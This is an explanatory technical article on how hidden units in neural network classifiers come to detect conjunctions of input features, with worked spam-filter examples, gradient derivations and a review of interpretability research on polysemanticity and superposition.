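# How hidden units in a classifier come to encode conjunctions of input features, and how to measure whether they discriminate between classes

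## What a hidden unit computes and when it detects a conjunction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling an email as spam or legitimate. A neural network classifier does this with layers of small arithmetic units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units, or neurons. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside them until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples, without anyone deciding in advance what a particular hidden unit should respond to.

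After training, some hidden units are active only when several features of the input occur together. A feature here is a property that is either present or absent, such as a particular word in a message, and a conjunction (logical AND) is the joint presence of two or more features. A conjunction can indicate a class even when the individual features do not. For example, many legitimate messages contain the word "free" and many contain "click", but a message with both may be much more likely to be spam. To understand how a trained network reaches its decisions, it therefore helps to find the units that respond to conjunctions and measure how strongly each conjunction is associated with a class.

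### From inputs to class scores

The simplest network in which the problem arises has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) set it out in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. With the most common choice of function the formula is

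h = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of input values, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The bias is b. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The result h is the unit's activation, and the unit is active when h is above 0. Older networks often use the sigmoid, a smooth curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid unit never reaches 0, so it counts as active when its activation is above a chosen threshold. When every feature is either present or absent, each input value is 1 or 0, and the weighted sum is the total of the weights on the features that are present.

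A second set of weights, the output weights, turns the hidden activations into class scores. The score for spam is the sum of each hidden unit's activation times its output weight for spam. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this last stage is ordinary logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with the hidden activations in place of the raw inputs. So in this kind of network, a combination of features can change a class score by more than the sum of their separate effects only if some hidden unit responds to them nonlinearly.

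### How the bias sets the logic

If two features each have a weight of 1, the weighted sum counts how many of them are present, and the bias sets how high that count must be for the unit to become active.

| Features present | Weighted sum | Activation with bias −1.5 | Activation with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With a bias of −1.5, the unit is active only when both features occur, which is AND. With a bias of −0.5, it is active when at least one occurs, which is OR. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) includes a diagram of a hidden unit with a threshold of 1.5, equivalent to a bias of −1.5, that comes on only when both of its inputs are on.

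The bias can vary within a range without changing what the unit computes. With weights of 1, any bias above −2 and no higher than −1 gives AND, and any bias above −1 and no higher than 0 gives OR. At −2 or below the unit never becomes active, and above 0 it is active on every input. Jurafsky and Martin can therefore use −1 for AND, while the course notes *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* use −1.5. The weights don't have to be equal either. For two positive weights, the unit computes AND whenever the size of its negative bias is at least the larger weight and less than the sum of the two. Trained networks tend to have weights and biases that vary in this way. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and found units that worked by "soft Boolean logic", with biases of whatever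 size the learned weights required.

The unit in the OR column outputs 0.5 for one feature and 1.5 for two, so it computes OR only in the sense of being active or inactive. The next layer still receives a larger number when both features are present. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proves that no choice of weights removes this difference. To output 0 when neither feature is present, the unit needs a bias b of 0 or less. To output exactly 1 for each feature alone, it needs both weights equal to 1 − b. With both features present it then outputs 2 − b, which is at least 2. A unit can, however, compute AND exactly for any number of features r. With weights of 1 and a bias of −(r − 1), it outputs 1 when all r features are present and 0 otherwise.

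If a unit has a weight of 1 on each of N features and a bias of −(M − 0.5), it is active exactly when at least M of the features are present. It computes AND when M = N and OR when M = 1. With three features and a bias of −1.5, it is active when at least two are present. Rumelhart and colleagues found that training produced units of this sort in networks trained to report whether the input contained an odd number of 1s. In the general pattern they describe, the first hidden unit is active when the input contains at least one 1, the second when it contains at least two, and so on, and output weights of alternating sign convert this count into odd or even.

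A single conjunctive rule usually describes a hidden neuron poorly, according to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), because many different input patterns activate it. The paper searches for M-of-N rules instead, partly because they resemble the unit's own computation. For example, a unit with ten features, weights of 1 and a bias of −4.5 becomes active when any five of the features are present. The M-of-N rule "at least 5 of 10" describes this unit, whereas a list of conjunctions would need 252 entries, one for each way to pick five features.

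Features that must be absent take negative weights. For example, ReLU(free − click − 0.5) is active only for messages that contain "free" and lack "click". In general, each feature that must be present gets a weight of 1, each that must be absent gets −1, and the bias is −(p − 0.5), where p is the number of features that must be present. If p is 0, the bias is 0.5 and the unit computes the logical NOR, so it is active only when none of its features occurs. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which builds logic circuits out of ReLU units, notes that AND and NOR have the same structure and differ only in the signs of the weights and in the bias. Training can also produce such units. One of the networks that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on a two-input problem developed a hidden unit that came on when neither input was on. An analyst who looks only for features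 that are present would be unable to explain such a unit's activity.

### What a linear unit leaves out

A hidden unit detects a conjunction of two features when the effect of one feature on its output depends on whether the other is present. For example, in the unit ReLU(free + click − 1.5), adding "click" to a message raises the activation from 0 to 0.5 if the message contains "free", and leaves it at 0 otherwise. Without the ReLU, the unit outputs −1.5 for a message with neither word, −0.5 for a message with one, and 0.5 for a message with both. The output is still highest for the conjunction, but the unit doesn't detect it, because "click" raises the output by 1 whether or not the message contains "free".

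A hidden layer without a nonlinear function can be replaced by a single set of weights from input to output, however many units it has, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Rumelhart and colleagues set linear hidden units aside for this reason.

A linear classifier can still compute a single AND correctly, because it chooses between classes by applying a threshold. For example, free + click − 1.5 is positive for messages with both words and negative for all others. But the result of that threshold is the final classification, so no later stage can combine it with other evidence. A hidden unit applies its threshold before the output layer, which can then add or subtract the result along with other evidence.

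*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes rules that apply when "at least", "at most" or "exactly" some number of conditions hold. A single unit can express "at least" and, with negative weights, "at most". It cannot express exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present, even if it only has to be active on the right inputs. The unit needs b ≤ 0 to be inactive when neither feature is present, and it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 to be active on each feature alone. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit is therefore also active when both features are present, but XOR requires it to be inactive then.

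Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. In Jurafsky and Martin's solution, one computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The output is 1 − 0 = 1 when one feature is present and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. Rumelhart and colleagues also drew a version with one hidden unit, which works only because the inputs also connect directly to the output. In both designs, an AND unit with an output weight of −2 detects the conjunction perfectly and cancels the evidence that the two features supply separately.

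A layer can represent a conjunction across many units, without a dedicated unit for it. In *Intersecting regions*, Wiles and Ollila (1992) trained a network with 20 hidden units to reproduce descriptions of 100 simple scenes, each with up to two objects of three possible shapes and three possible colours. They treated the 20 activations for each scene as a point in a 20-dimensional space and searched for directions that best separated groups of scenes they had labelled beforehand. Scenes with a red object filled one region, scenes with a blue object filled another, and scenes with one of each lay in the overlap. The network was not a classifier, and it had to keep every colour and shape distinguishable in order to reproduce them. The result therefore shows that a layer can represent conjunctions this way, but not how often classifiers do. The small networks of Adler and colleagues show a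 different kind of sharing, in which several units compute the same conjunction and together encode it.

### A mailbox of 1,000 messages

Suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 messages, 200 of them spam, and one hidden unit in a spam filter is the AND unit ReLU(free + click − 1.5). The variables "free" and "click" are each 1 if that word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise.

| Words in the message | Spam | Not spam | All messages | Unit's activation |
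|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" and "click" | 100 | 20 | 120 | 0.5 |
| "free" only | 40 | 180 | 220 | 0 |
| "click" only | 30 | 160 | 190 | 0 |
| neither | 30 | 440 | 470 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | |

Neither "free" nor "click" is a strong sign of spam by itself. "Free" occurs in 140 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, and "click" occurs in 130 spam messages and 180 legitimate ones. Of the 120 messages that contain both words, 100 are spam.

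Calling this unit a spam detector conflates what activates it, which class the activating inputs belong to, and whether the classifier uses it.

The hidden unit's weights and bias determine what activates it. Here, "free" together with "click" activates it, and would do so even if the mailbox held no spam.

Whether those messages are spam or legitimate is a property of the mail. If the filter were moved to a web shop whose customers have asked for its newsletters, the two words might occur together in 400 legitimate messages and 100 spam ones. The unit would be unchanged, but most of the messages that activate it would be legitimate. The table does not depend on the network either, since a plain text search for the two words would find the same 120 messages. Statistics such as precision and recall measure the link between the conjunction and the class, and they would be the same for the text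 search as for the unit.

Whether the classifier uses the unit depends on the unit's output weights. Suppose they are 4 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. On the 120 messages with both words, the unit then adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the spam score, which multiplies the odds of spam by about 7.4. On the other 880 it adds nothing. If the two output weights are equal, whether both 0 or both 4, the unit still picks out the same messages but has no effect on any decision, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. An output weight of −4 for spam would make the unit lower the spam score on messages that are mostly spam. The AND unit plays this role in the XOR networks, and a trained filter could learn such a weight if its other units had already overweighted "free" and "click".

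## How training produces units that respond to conjunctions

The AND unit in the mailbox example has weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 because those numbers are easy to work with. A real spam filter starts with random weights, and training changes them in small steps that reduce its errors on labelled messages. These steps can turn a unit that is active when either of two words is present into one that is active only when both are. The rule for a single step is short enough to follow by hand.

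### The gradient for one unit

In a spam filter with a single output, the score f is the sum of each hidden unit's activation h times its output weight a, plus an output bias c. A sigmoid turns f into a probability p that the message is spam. The label y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The error e = y − p is positive when the score is too low and negative when it is too high. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for this kind of classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to f is −e.

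A weight wᵢ reaches the score in three stages. It changes the unit's weighted sum in proportion to xᵢ, the weighted sum plus the bias changes the activation only if the total is above 0, and the activation changes the score in proportion to a. Multiplying the three effects by −e gives the gradient, and gradient descent moves each number a small distance against it. If η is the step size, a message that activates the unit makes these changes:

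Δwᵢ = η e a xᵢ

Δb = η e a

Δa = η e h

A message that leaves the unit inactive changes none of them. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) also uses the first two expressions, summed over a batch of examples, as a step in a proof that a ReLU network can learn an OR of conjunctions.

Suppose a is positive. When a message activates the unit, training raises the weights of the words in that message if it is spam and lowers them if it is legitimate. Words missing from the message have xᵢ = 0, so their weights stay the same. But the bias changes with every message that activates the unit, and this difference can turn OR into AND.

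### One update, from OR towards AND

An OR unit starts with weights of 1 on "free" and "click", a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of 1, and the output bias c starts at −1. The training set contains one spam message with both words and two legitimate messages with one word each. The spam message scores 0.5 and each legitimate message scores −0.5, so their spam probabilities are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.38. Each error has size 0.38. With a step size of about 0.26, each message moves each number it affects by 0.1.

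| Message | Error | Change in "free" weight | Change in "click" weight | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both words, spam | +0.38 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| "free" only, legitimate | −0.38 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| "click" only, legitimate | −0.38 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The changes to each weight cancel because each word occurs in one spam message and one legitimate message. The bias falls because two of the three messages that activate the unit are legitimate. If the errors and the output weight stayed the same, the bias would reach −1 after five updates. The unit would then compute AND, because it would output 0 for either word alone and 1 for both.

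The weights can grow while the bias falls even when the errors are unequal. Let P be the total error on messages with both words, and let F and C be the sizes of the opposite errors on messages with only "free" and only "click". The weight on "free" changes in proportion to P − F, the weight on "click" in proportion to P − C, and the bias in proportion to P − F − C. The weights therefore grow and the bias falls whenever F and C are each smaller than P but add up to more than P.

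In the mailbox of 1,000 messages, an OR unit still moves towards AND even though F and C are larger than P. Suppose that the unit's output weight is small and positive and that the filter gives every message a spam probability of 0.5, as it might early in training. Each spam message then has an error of +0.5 and each legitimate one −0.5. The net error is 50 − 10 = 40 for the 120 messages with both words, −70 for the 220 with only "free" and −65 for the 190 with only "click". The 470 messages with neither word don't activate the unit. The "free" weight therefore changes in proportion to 40 − 70 = −30, the "click" weight to 40 − 65 = −25 and the bias to 40 − 70 − 65 = −95. If a net error of 1,000 changes a weight or bias by 1, and the errors stay fixed, four updates take the weights from 1 to 0.88 and 0.90 and the bias from −0.5 to −0.88. The unit then outputs 0.90 for both words, 0.02 for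 "click" alone and 0 for "free" alone.

### Where the simple picture fails

Once the legitimate messages no longer activate the unit, they stop changing its weights and bias. In the three-message example, only the spam message contributes to the next update, which raises both weights and the bias by 0.1. The unit then responds to single words again, and the following two updates lower the bias by 0.2, leaving the weights at 1.1 and the bias at −1.1. The unit therefore stays close to the border between OR and AND while its response to the pair grows, and the growth slows as the filter's errors shrink.

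Training can't correct a unit's starting weights using messages on which the unit is inactive. If a unit's random starting weights and bias leave it inactive on every training message, its gradient is always 0 and it never changes. A unit that starts with a positive weight on "free" and a large negative weight on "click" is inactive on messages that contain both words, so the spam among them cannot raise either weight.

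The error e depends on the whole network's output, so what one unit learns depends on the others. If other units already give the pair a high spam score, P is close to 0 and training barely pushes this unit towards the conjunction. A single word that predicts spam almost perfectly can have the same effect and stop the network from learning the conjunction.

The optimizer also affects the weights and bias that a unit learns. Many experiments use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps for each parameter. Its first steps are roughly the same size for every parameter, whatever the size of the gradient. In the mailbox example, both weights and the bias would therefore fall at roughly the same rate. The unit would still reach AND, but with different values, namely weights of 0.75 and a bias of −0.75.

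For a unit with a negative output weight, every direction in the derivation reverses, so legitimate messages that activate it raise its weights and bias, and spam lowers them. Such a unit tends to become a detector of legitimate mail, for instance of messages with "free" but not "click". Training can also change the sign of the output weight. Since h is never negative, the formula for Δa means that spam never lowers a unit's output weight and legitimate mail never raises it. Adler and colleagues use this to explain why about half of the hidden units in their experiments ended up with negative output weights when there were equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but very few did when 90% of the examples were positive.

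### Eight conjunctions in sixteen units

The derivation covers one unit and two words, but Adler and colleagues trained small networks in which many units learn several conjunctions at once. Their simplest example has 16 inputs (x₀ to x₁₅), 16 hidden units and one output. The target was an OR of eight two-variable ANDs, such as x₃ AND x₁₁, with each variable in exactly one AND. They trained the network with Adam for 2,000 passes through 30,000 random inputs. Half the inputs satisfied the formula, and each input had two to six variables present.

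The raw table of weights looks disordered. Adler and colleagues placed the columns of paired variables side by side and kept only the units with positive output weights. In each of those units, the two variables of a pair had nearly identical weights. For example, the weights on x₃ and x₁₁ were both positive on units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and this set of units is the code for x₃ AND x₁₁. The code for x₉ AND x₁₃ is units 0, 6, 8 and 14, and the code for x₅ AND x₁₂ is units 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Every unit with a positive output weight had a clearly negative bias, as expected from the derivation. The pairing is regular enough that a simple correlation between columns can recover the formula from the weights.

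These units are polysemantic. Unit 4, for example, belongs to the codes of four conjunctions: x₃ AND x₁₁, x₀ AND x₄, x₇ AND x₁₅, and x₁ AND x₁₄. It therefore responds about as strongly to x₃ with x₄, which makes no conjunction true, as to x₃ with x₁₁, and on its own it often gives the wrong answer. The network can still distinguish the two inputs because x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on six units of this kind, while x₃ and x₄ both have positive weights on only two, units 0 and 4.

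Units with negative output weights remove much of the remaining error. Unit 3 has positive weights on both x₃ and x₄, so it activates strongly and lowers the output when the two occur together. Its weights on x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so their contributions largely cancel when those two occur together, and the unit lowers the output much less. Adler and colleagues describe these units as essentially computing XOR on each pair, which takes two units per pair. One unit with a positive weight on x₃ and a negative weight on x₁₁ can respond to x₃ without x₁₁, and another can respond to x₁₁ without x₃.

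### When the conjunctions outnumber the units

To test when a network runs out of codes, Adler and colleagues trained larger networks on ORs of four-variable ANDs, which they call clauses. These networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, and the number of clauses ranged from 2 to 64. To make the false examples hard, they included three of the four variables of some clause in each one, and possibly a few other variables. They averaged the results over ten random formulas for each setting.

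Training error appeared once there were about as many clauses as hidden units. To explain this, Adler and colleagues counted, for each clause, the units with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four of the clause's variables. With 4 clauses and 64 hidden units, there were about 14 such units per clause. The number fell as they added clauses, and in networks of all three sizes, the error appeared once the average dropped below a value between 1.5 and 2.

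The average has to fall because the clauses share a limited number of positive weights. In a network with j hidden units, ℓ inputs and k clauses, about half of the units have positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those units are positive, which leaves about jℓ/4 positive weights for building codes. A unit must use four of them to join the code of one clause, so if different clauses rarely share variables, the average code can contain at most about jℓ/(16k) units. For 32 units, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this limit is 2, and the trained networks came very close to it.

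With 32 inputs the limit simplifies to 2j/k, which equals 2 exactly when there are as many clauses as units. The match between clauses and units is therefore partly a result of the number of inputs. If the same threshold held with 64 inputs, errors would, by this calculation, begin at about twice as many clauses as units. Two-variable clauses can share positive weights much more often, and Adler and colleagues found that networks could learn many more of them.

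If each weight is positive half the time, one unit in 16 will have four positive weights on a clause by chance. Adler and colleagues therefore compared the trained weights with random ones that had the same proportions of positive values. They found the pattern more often in the trained networks, so training probably creates the codes. The evidence linking short codes to error is weaker, because it comes from comparing networks with different numbers of clauses and units. The researchers did not delete codes from a working network to see whether error followed.

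In the same experiments, almost every unit with a positive output weight had a negative bias when there were few clauses. Beyond about 15 to 20 clauses, more and more of these units had a positive bias, in networks of all three sizes. At about the same point, units with three positive weights and one negative weight on a clause became more common than expected by chance. Adler and colleagues suggest that the negative weight replaces the negative bias. Training can therefore stop a unit from responding too easily by lowering its bias, but when a layer encodes many clauses, other weights can have the same effect.

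They also tracked the weights during training in a network with 32 units and four clauses. Units with four positive weights on a clause became much more common during the first pass through the data and stopped increasing after the second. Training error was then still around 55%, no better than guessing on balanced data. It reached zero only after the units with negative output weights had also changed. Many of these developed one positive and three negative weights on a clause, together with a positive bias. A unit with weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, for example, is inactive when all four variables are present and active when one of the three with negative weights is missing. Detecting the missing variable was essential to the task because every false example came close to completing a clause. These counts track only the signs of weights in clauses of one size, so they don't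 show whether training learns small conjunctions before large ones. Masking experiments can measure that directly.

### Why units become polysemantic

The network with eight conjunctions had 16 hidden units, more than enough to give each conjunction its own unit, but it still used overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent is more likely to arrive at an overlapping solution, and then stay there, because there are far more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones. They offer no proof and say that evidence for or against the idea would be useful.

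The gradient suggests how one unit could keep responding to two conjunctions. Suppose a unit starts with positive weights on x₃, x₁₁, x₀ and x₄. True examples of x₃ AND x₁₁ and of x₀ AND x₄ both raise its weights. Only false examples that mix the pairs, such as x₃ with x₄, push the unit away from this overlap. Once other units have cancelled the error on those examples, as unit 3 does in the trained network, almost no gradient remains to separate the two conjunctions. Lecomte and colleagues describe a similar process for single features in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Random starting weights can assign several features to one unit by chance, and training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are plenty of units. In their theory and experiments, regularization and noise in the activations could each cause this.

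An older explanation is that the layer has too few units. When a layer represents more features than it has units, which is usually called *superposition*, some units must respond to several features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how the loss function favors this when the features are independent, and notes that polysemantic units can have other causes. Having too few units can't explain what happens in the network with eight conjunctions, though it may well matter in the networks with 64 clauses and 16 units.

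If overlap depends partly on where training starts, a different start should reduce it. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports this for a task in which the network had to decode 512 separate features. Networks that started with negative biases developed more units that responded to a single feature. When there were more than 512 units, these networks also had lower loss than the more polysemantic ones, so ordinary training had missed better solutions that it could have reached. However, the task involved single features, and nobody has shown that starting with negative biases also separates conjunctions.

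Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey the proposed explanations in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and conclude that no one has measured their relative contributions in a trained model.

### Computing every pair with few units

Conjunctions can share hidden units much more than they did in these small networks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows this theoretically for a layer that must make the AND of every pair of m features available at once. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one hidden unit for each. The paper's construction needs far fewer units when m is large, provided that only a few features are ever present together.

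Each unit receives a small random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. The next layer detects a particular pair by averaging the outputs of all the units that receive both members. Suppose 20 units receive both "free" and "click", and two of them also receive "invoice". If a message contains only "free" and "click", all 20 units output 1, so the average is 1. If it contains only "free" and "invoice", two of the 20 output 1 and the average is 0.1. If it contains all three words, 18 units output 1 and two output 2, for an average of 1.1. Each unit is unreliable on its own, but the average is close to correct because any other word is an input to only a few of the 20.

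Hänni and colleagues prove that, as the number of features m becomes very large, the number of units needed grows only as a power of log m, divided by the square of the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the logarithmic factor, (log₂ m)⁸, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. A permitted error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100. If the unknown constant in the bound were 1, the construction would use about five times as many units as there are pairs of features.

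Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of any two input features from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. When both features are present, they push a unit's total further from 0, on average, if their weights in that unit have the same sign than if the signs differ. Same-sign units therefore have higher average activations after the ReLU. Subtracting the activations of the opposite-sign units from those of the same-sign units, with suitable scaling, estimates the AND. Finding a conjunction in a hidden layer with a trained linear readout therefore doesn't show that training the classifier put it there, or that the classifier uses it.

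Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on this all-pairs task to see which solution they would learn. The standard setting had 100 input features, exactly three of them present at a time, 1,000 hidden units, and a separate output for each pair. The trained networks were accurate, but their weights did not match the sparse construction. Each unit had a substantial weight on every feature, and these weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern to which features got which value.

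For any pair of features, such weights divide the units into four groups. The table uses Newgas's example values, with a bias of 0.05 and no other features present.

| Features present | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
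| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined output is four times the difference between the summed outputs of the two groups with equal weights and those of the two groups with unequal weights. It equals AND exactly, although no single group computes AND. Units with two positive weights are most active when both features are present, but each feature adds 0.1 whether or not the other is there, so these units don't detect the conjunction on these four inputs. The nonlinearity comes from the other three groups, where a feature with a negative weight turns the unit off. A third feature would disturb all these values, and the readout reduces that disturbance by averaging over many units in each group.

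Newgas suggests that training might prefer this dense solution partly because every unit contributes to every output, which averages the noise over more units. In Newgas's approximate analysis of a network with d units and m features, the dense solution has less error than the sparse one when s, the number of features present at once, grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Because this condition concerns growth rates, it is weak evidence about networks of this size. With 1,000 units and 100 features, √d/log²m is about 1.5 using natural logarithms, which is less than the three features present at once. The sparse construction would also be barely sparse at that size, because each unit would take input from about two thirds of the features.

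The other reason is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which Newgas used in training. Ten weights of 0.1 add up to 1 and have a total penalty of 0.1, while a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. Spreading a computation across many units therefore lowers the penalty. Even networks with 4,950 hidden units, enough for one per pair, did not use a separate unit for each pair.

Newgas also froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trained only the readout. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse by only a constant factor. The output weights therefore account for much of the network's ability to tell pairs apart, as the theorem about random layers would suggest. But the inputs had to be sparse. When ten or more of the 100 features were present at once, training began to produce worse solutions, some of which simply added the two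 features together.

### Why the two trained networks differ

Adler and colleagues' network and Newgas's networks each consist of one layer of ReLU units trained on two-variable ANDs. In Adler and colleagues' network, paired variables share weights and each conjunction has an identifiable code, while in Newgas's networks every unit takes part in every conjunction. This difference must come from the rest of the setup.

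The most likely cause is the set of conjunctions the network has to separate. Sixteen variables form 120 pairs, and Adler and colleagues' formula contains only eight of them. The network must accept x₃ with x₁₁ and reject x₃ with x₄, and giving x₃ and x₁₁ similar weights helps it do so. In Newgas's task, all 4,950 pairs matter equally and each feature belongs to 99 of them, so no two features have a special relationship that similar weights could represent.

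The networks also differ in their number of outputs. With a single output, each hidden unit has one output weight, so it must count for or against the whole formula. The hidden layer then has to do most of the separation of true pairs from false ones. Newgas's networks have an output for every pair, with a separate weight from each hidden unit. The same unit can therefore count towards "free and click" and against "free and invoice", which is why even random hidden weights do fairly well.

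Weight decay may contribute to the difference, since Adler and colleagues don't list it among their training settings. The loss may also contribute. Adler and colleagues used cross-entropy, which mainly rewards outputs for being on the right side of a threshold, while Newgas used squared error, which rewards outputs close to 0 or 1. Having spare units is a poor explanation, because both studies found units shared between conjunctions even when there were enough for one per conjunction.

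No published experiment has changed these factors one at a time on an AND task. The closest evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a network with 50 hidden units was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed only the power to which the loss raised each error. With squared errors, the network learned half of the inputs almost perfectly and ignored the others. With the fourth power, which weights large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input then had a code of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When they moved the activations from one input's code to another's, the network's largest output moved to the second input in every pair they tested. On this task, then, changing the loss can be enough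 to determine whether codes appear. Networks that learn conjunctions therefore won't necessarily all arrange their units in the same way.

### A proof for one kind of network

Training often finds conjunctions in the experiments. The constructions show that suitable weights exist but, as Shi and colleagues note, do not guarantee that gradient training will find them. Barzilai provides a guarantee for a particular network and training method. The guarantee covers an OR of conjunctions and holds for every input distribution, whereas Adler and colleagues' counts of weight patterns depended considerably on the distribution they chose.

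The inputs come in m blocks of m² variables each, and the target is an OR of m conjunctions, one per block. With m = 3, for example, there are 27 variables in three blocks of nine. Each hidden unit is connected to only one block. It receives each variable in that block as two literals, one that is 1 when the variable is present and one that is 1 when it is absent. A literal is active when its value is 1.

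Training has two stages. The first is a single step on the hidden layer that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight and bias goes up by 1, goes down by 1 or stays the same. During this step, the method adds fresh random noise to each unit's bias for every training example. The second stage trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

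The noise makes a few units useful by chance, meaning that they have a positive output weight and are active on a small group of positive examples and inactive on all the others in the batch. The gradient update then adds 1 to such a unit's bias and to its weight on every literal that is active in at least one example of the group, and leaves its weights on the other literals unchanged. Since every input has the same number of active literals in a block, the unit's total on a new input equals a constant minus the number of its active literals that were inactive throughout the group, plus a small random term.

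For example, a block might have four variables and the conjunction x₁ AND x₂, with a useful unit that was active on two positive examples, 1100 and 1110. The literals inactive in both are "x₁ absent", "x₂ absent" and "x₄ present". The first two are the literals that violate the conjunction, but the third is included only because neither example happened to contain x₄. The count is 1 on the input 0110, because x₁ is absent, and also 1 on 1111, because x₄ is present. Apart from the small random term, the unit therefore responds identically to both inputs, although only 1111 satisfies the conjunction.

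Only linear combinations of many such units approximate the conjunction. Units with different biases combine to give 0 whenever the count exceeds a cutoff. Below the cutoff, the small random starting weights make it possible to build a polynomial that is 1 when no literal violates the conjunction and close to 0 otherwise. Barzilai proves that suitable output weights exist, with high probability, and that the second stage finds weights that do nearly as well. An analyst who inspected the hidden units one by one would find counters, even though the network as a whole had learned an OR of conjunctions.

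The theorem also shows that learning the hidden layer has an advantage over choosing the features before training. The total training time grows as the exponential of m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while a linear classifier that uses a fixed list of features needs a list whose length grows exponentially in m.

Barzilai's proof is for a network with block wiring, injected noise and separate training stages, and standard classifiers are usually trained without them. The network also needs enough units for the rare useful ones to occur. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the added noise, can achieve a comparable result under every input distribution.

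## Reading a unit's conjunctions from its weights

The weights and bias of a first-layer hidden unit determine exactly which combinations of features activate it. An analyst can list those combinations without running the network on any data, because the unit only adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. The list can be very long, though, and some combinations may never occur in a real input.

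### Listing the minimal activating sets

The weights have to be on a common scale before an analyst can compare them. They already are if every input is 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. But a spam filter might also receive the number of links in a message, and if that number runs from 0 to 20, a weight of 0.1 can add 2 to the unit's total. Multiplying each weight by the range of its input makes the weights comparable. Some networks code an absent feature as −1 instead of 0. A weight of w on such a feature is equivalent to a weight of 2w on a 0/1 feature and a bias that is lower by w.

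Suppose a unit has a bias of −1.5 and weights of 1.0 on "free", 0.8 on "click", 0.6 on "prize" and −0.5 on "invoice". It is active when the weights of the words in a message add up to more than 1.5.

| Words in the message | Total weight | Total if "invoice" also occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "click" and "prize" | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| "free" and "prize" | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| "free" and "click" | 1.8 | 1.3 |
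| all three | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Four totals exceed 1.5, and they reduce to three minimal sets, meaning sets of conditions that guarantee activation but no longer do so if any condition is dropped:

- "free" and "click", without "invoice"
- "free" and "prize", without "invoice"
- "free", "click" and "prize", with or without "invoice"

An analyst who looked only at the two largest weights would call the unit a detector of "free" and "click" and miss the other two sets. The sets also differ in how strongly they activate the unit. When "invoice" is absent, all three words together give an activation of 0.9, while "free" and "prize" give only 0.1, which may be too little to affect the classification.

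### Rules from trained networks

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a program that carries out this search. It looks for sets of positive weights whose sum exceeds the threshold, then finds the sets of negative weights that would bring each sum back below it. The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, so the program has to stop early. Even so, it produced about 300 rules for each of two DNA analysis problems.

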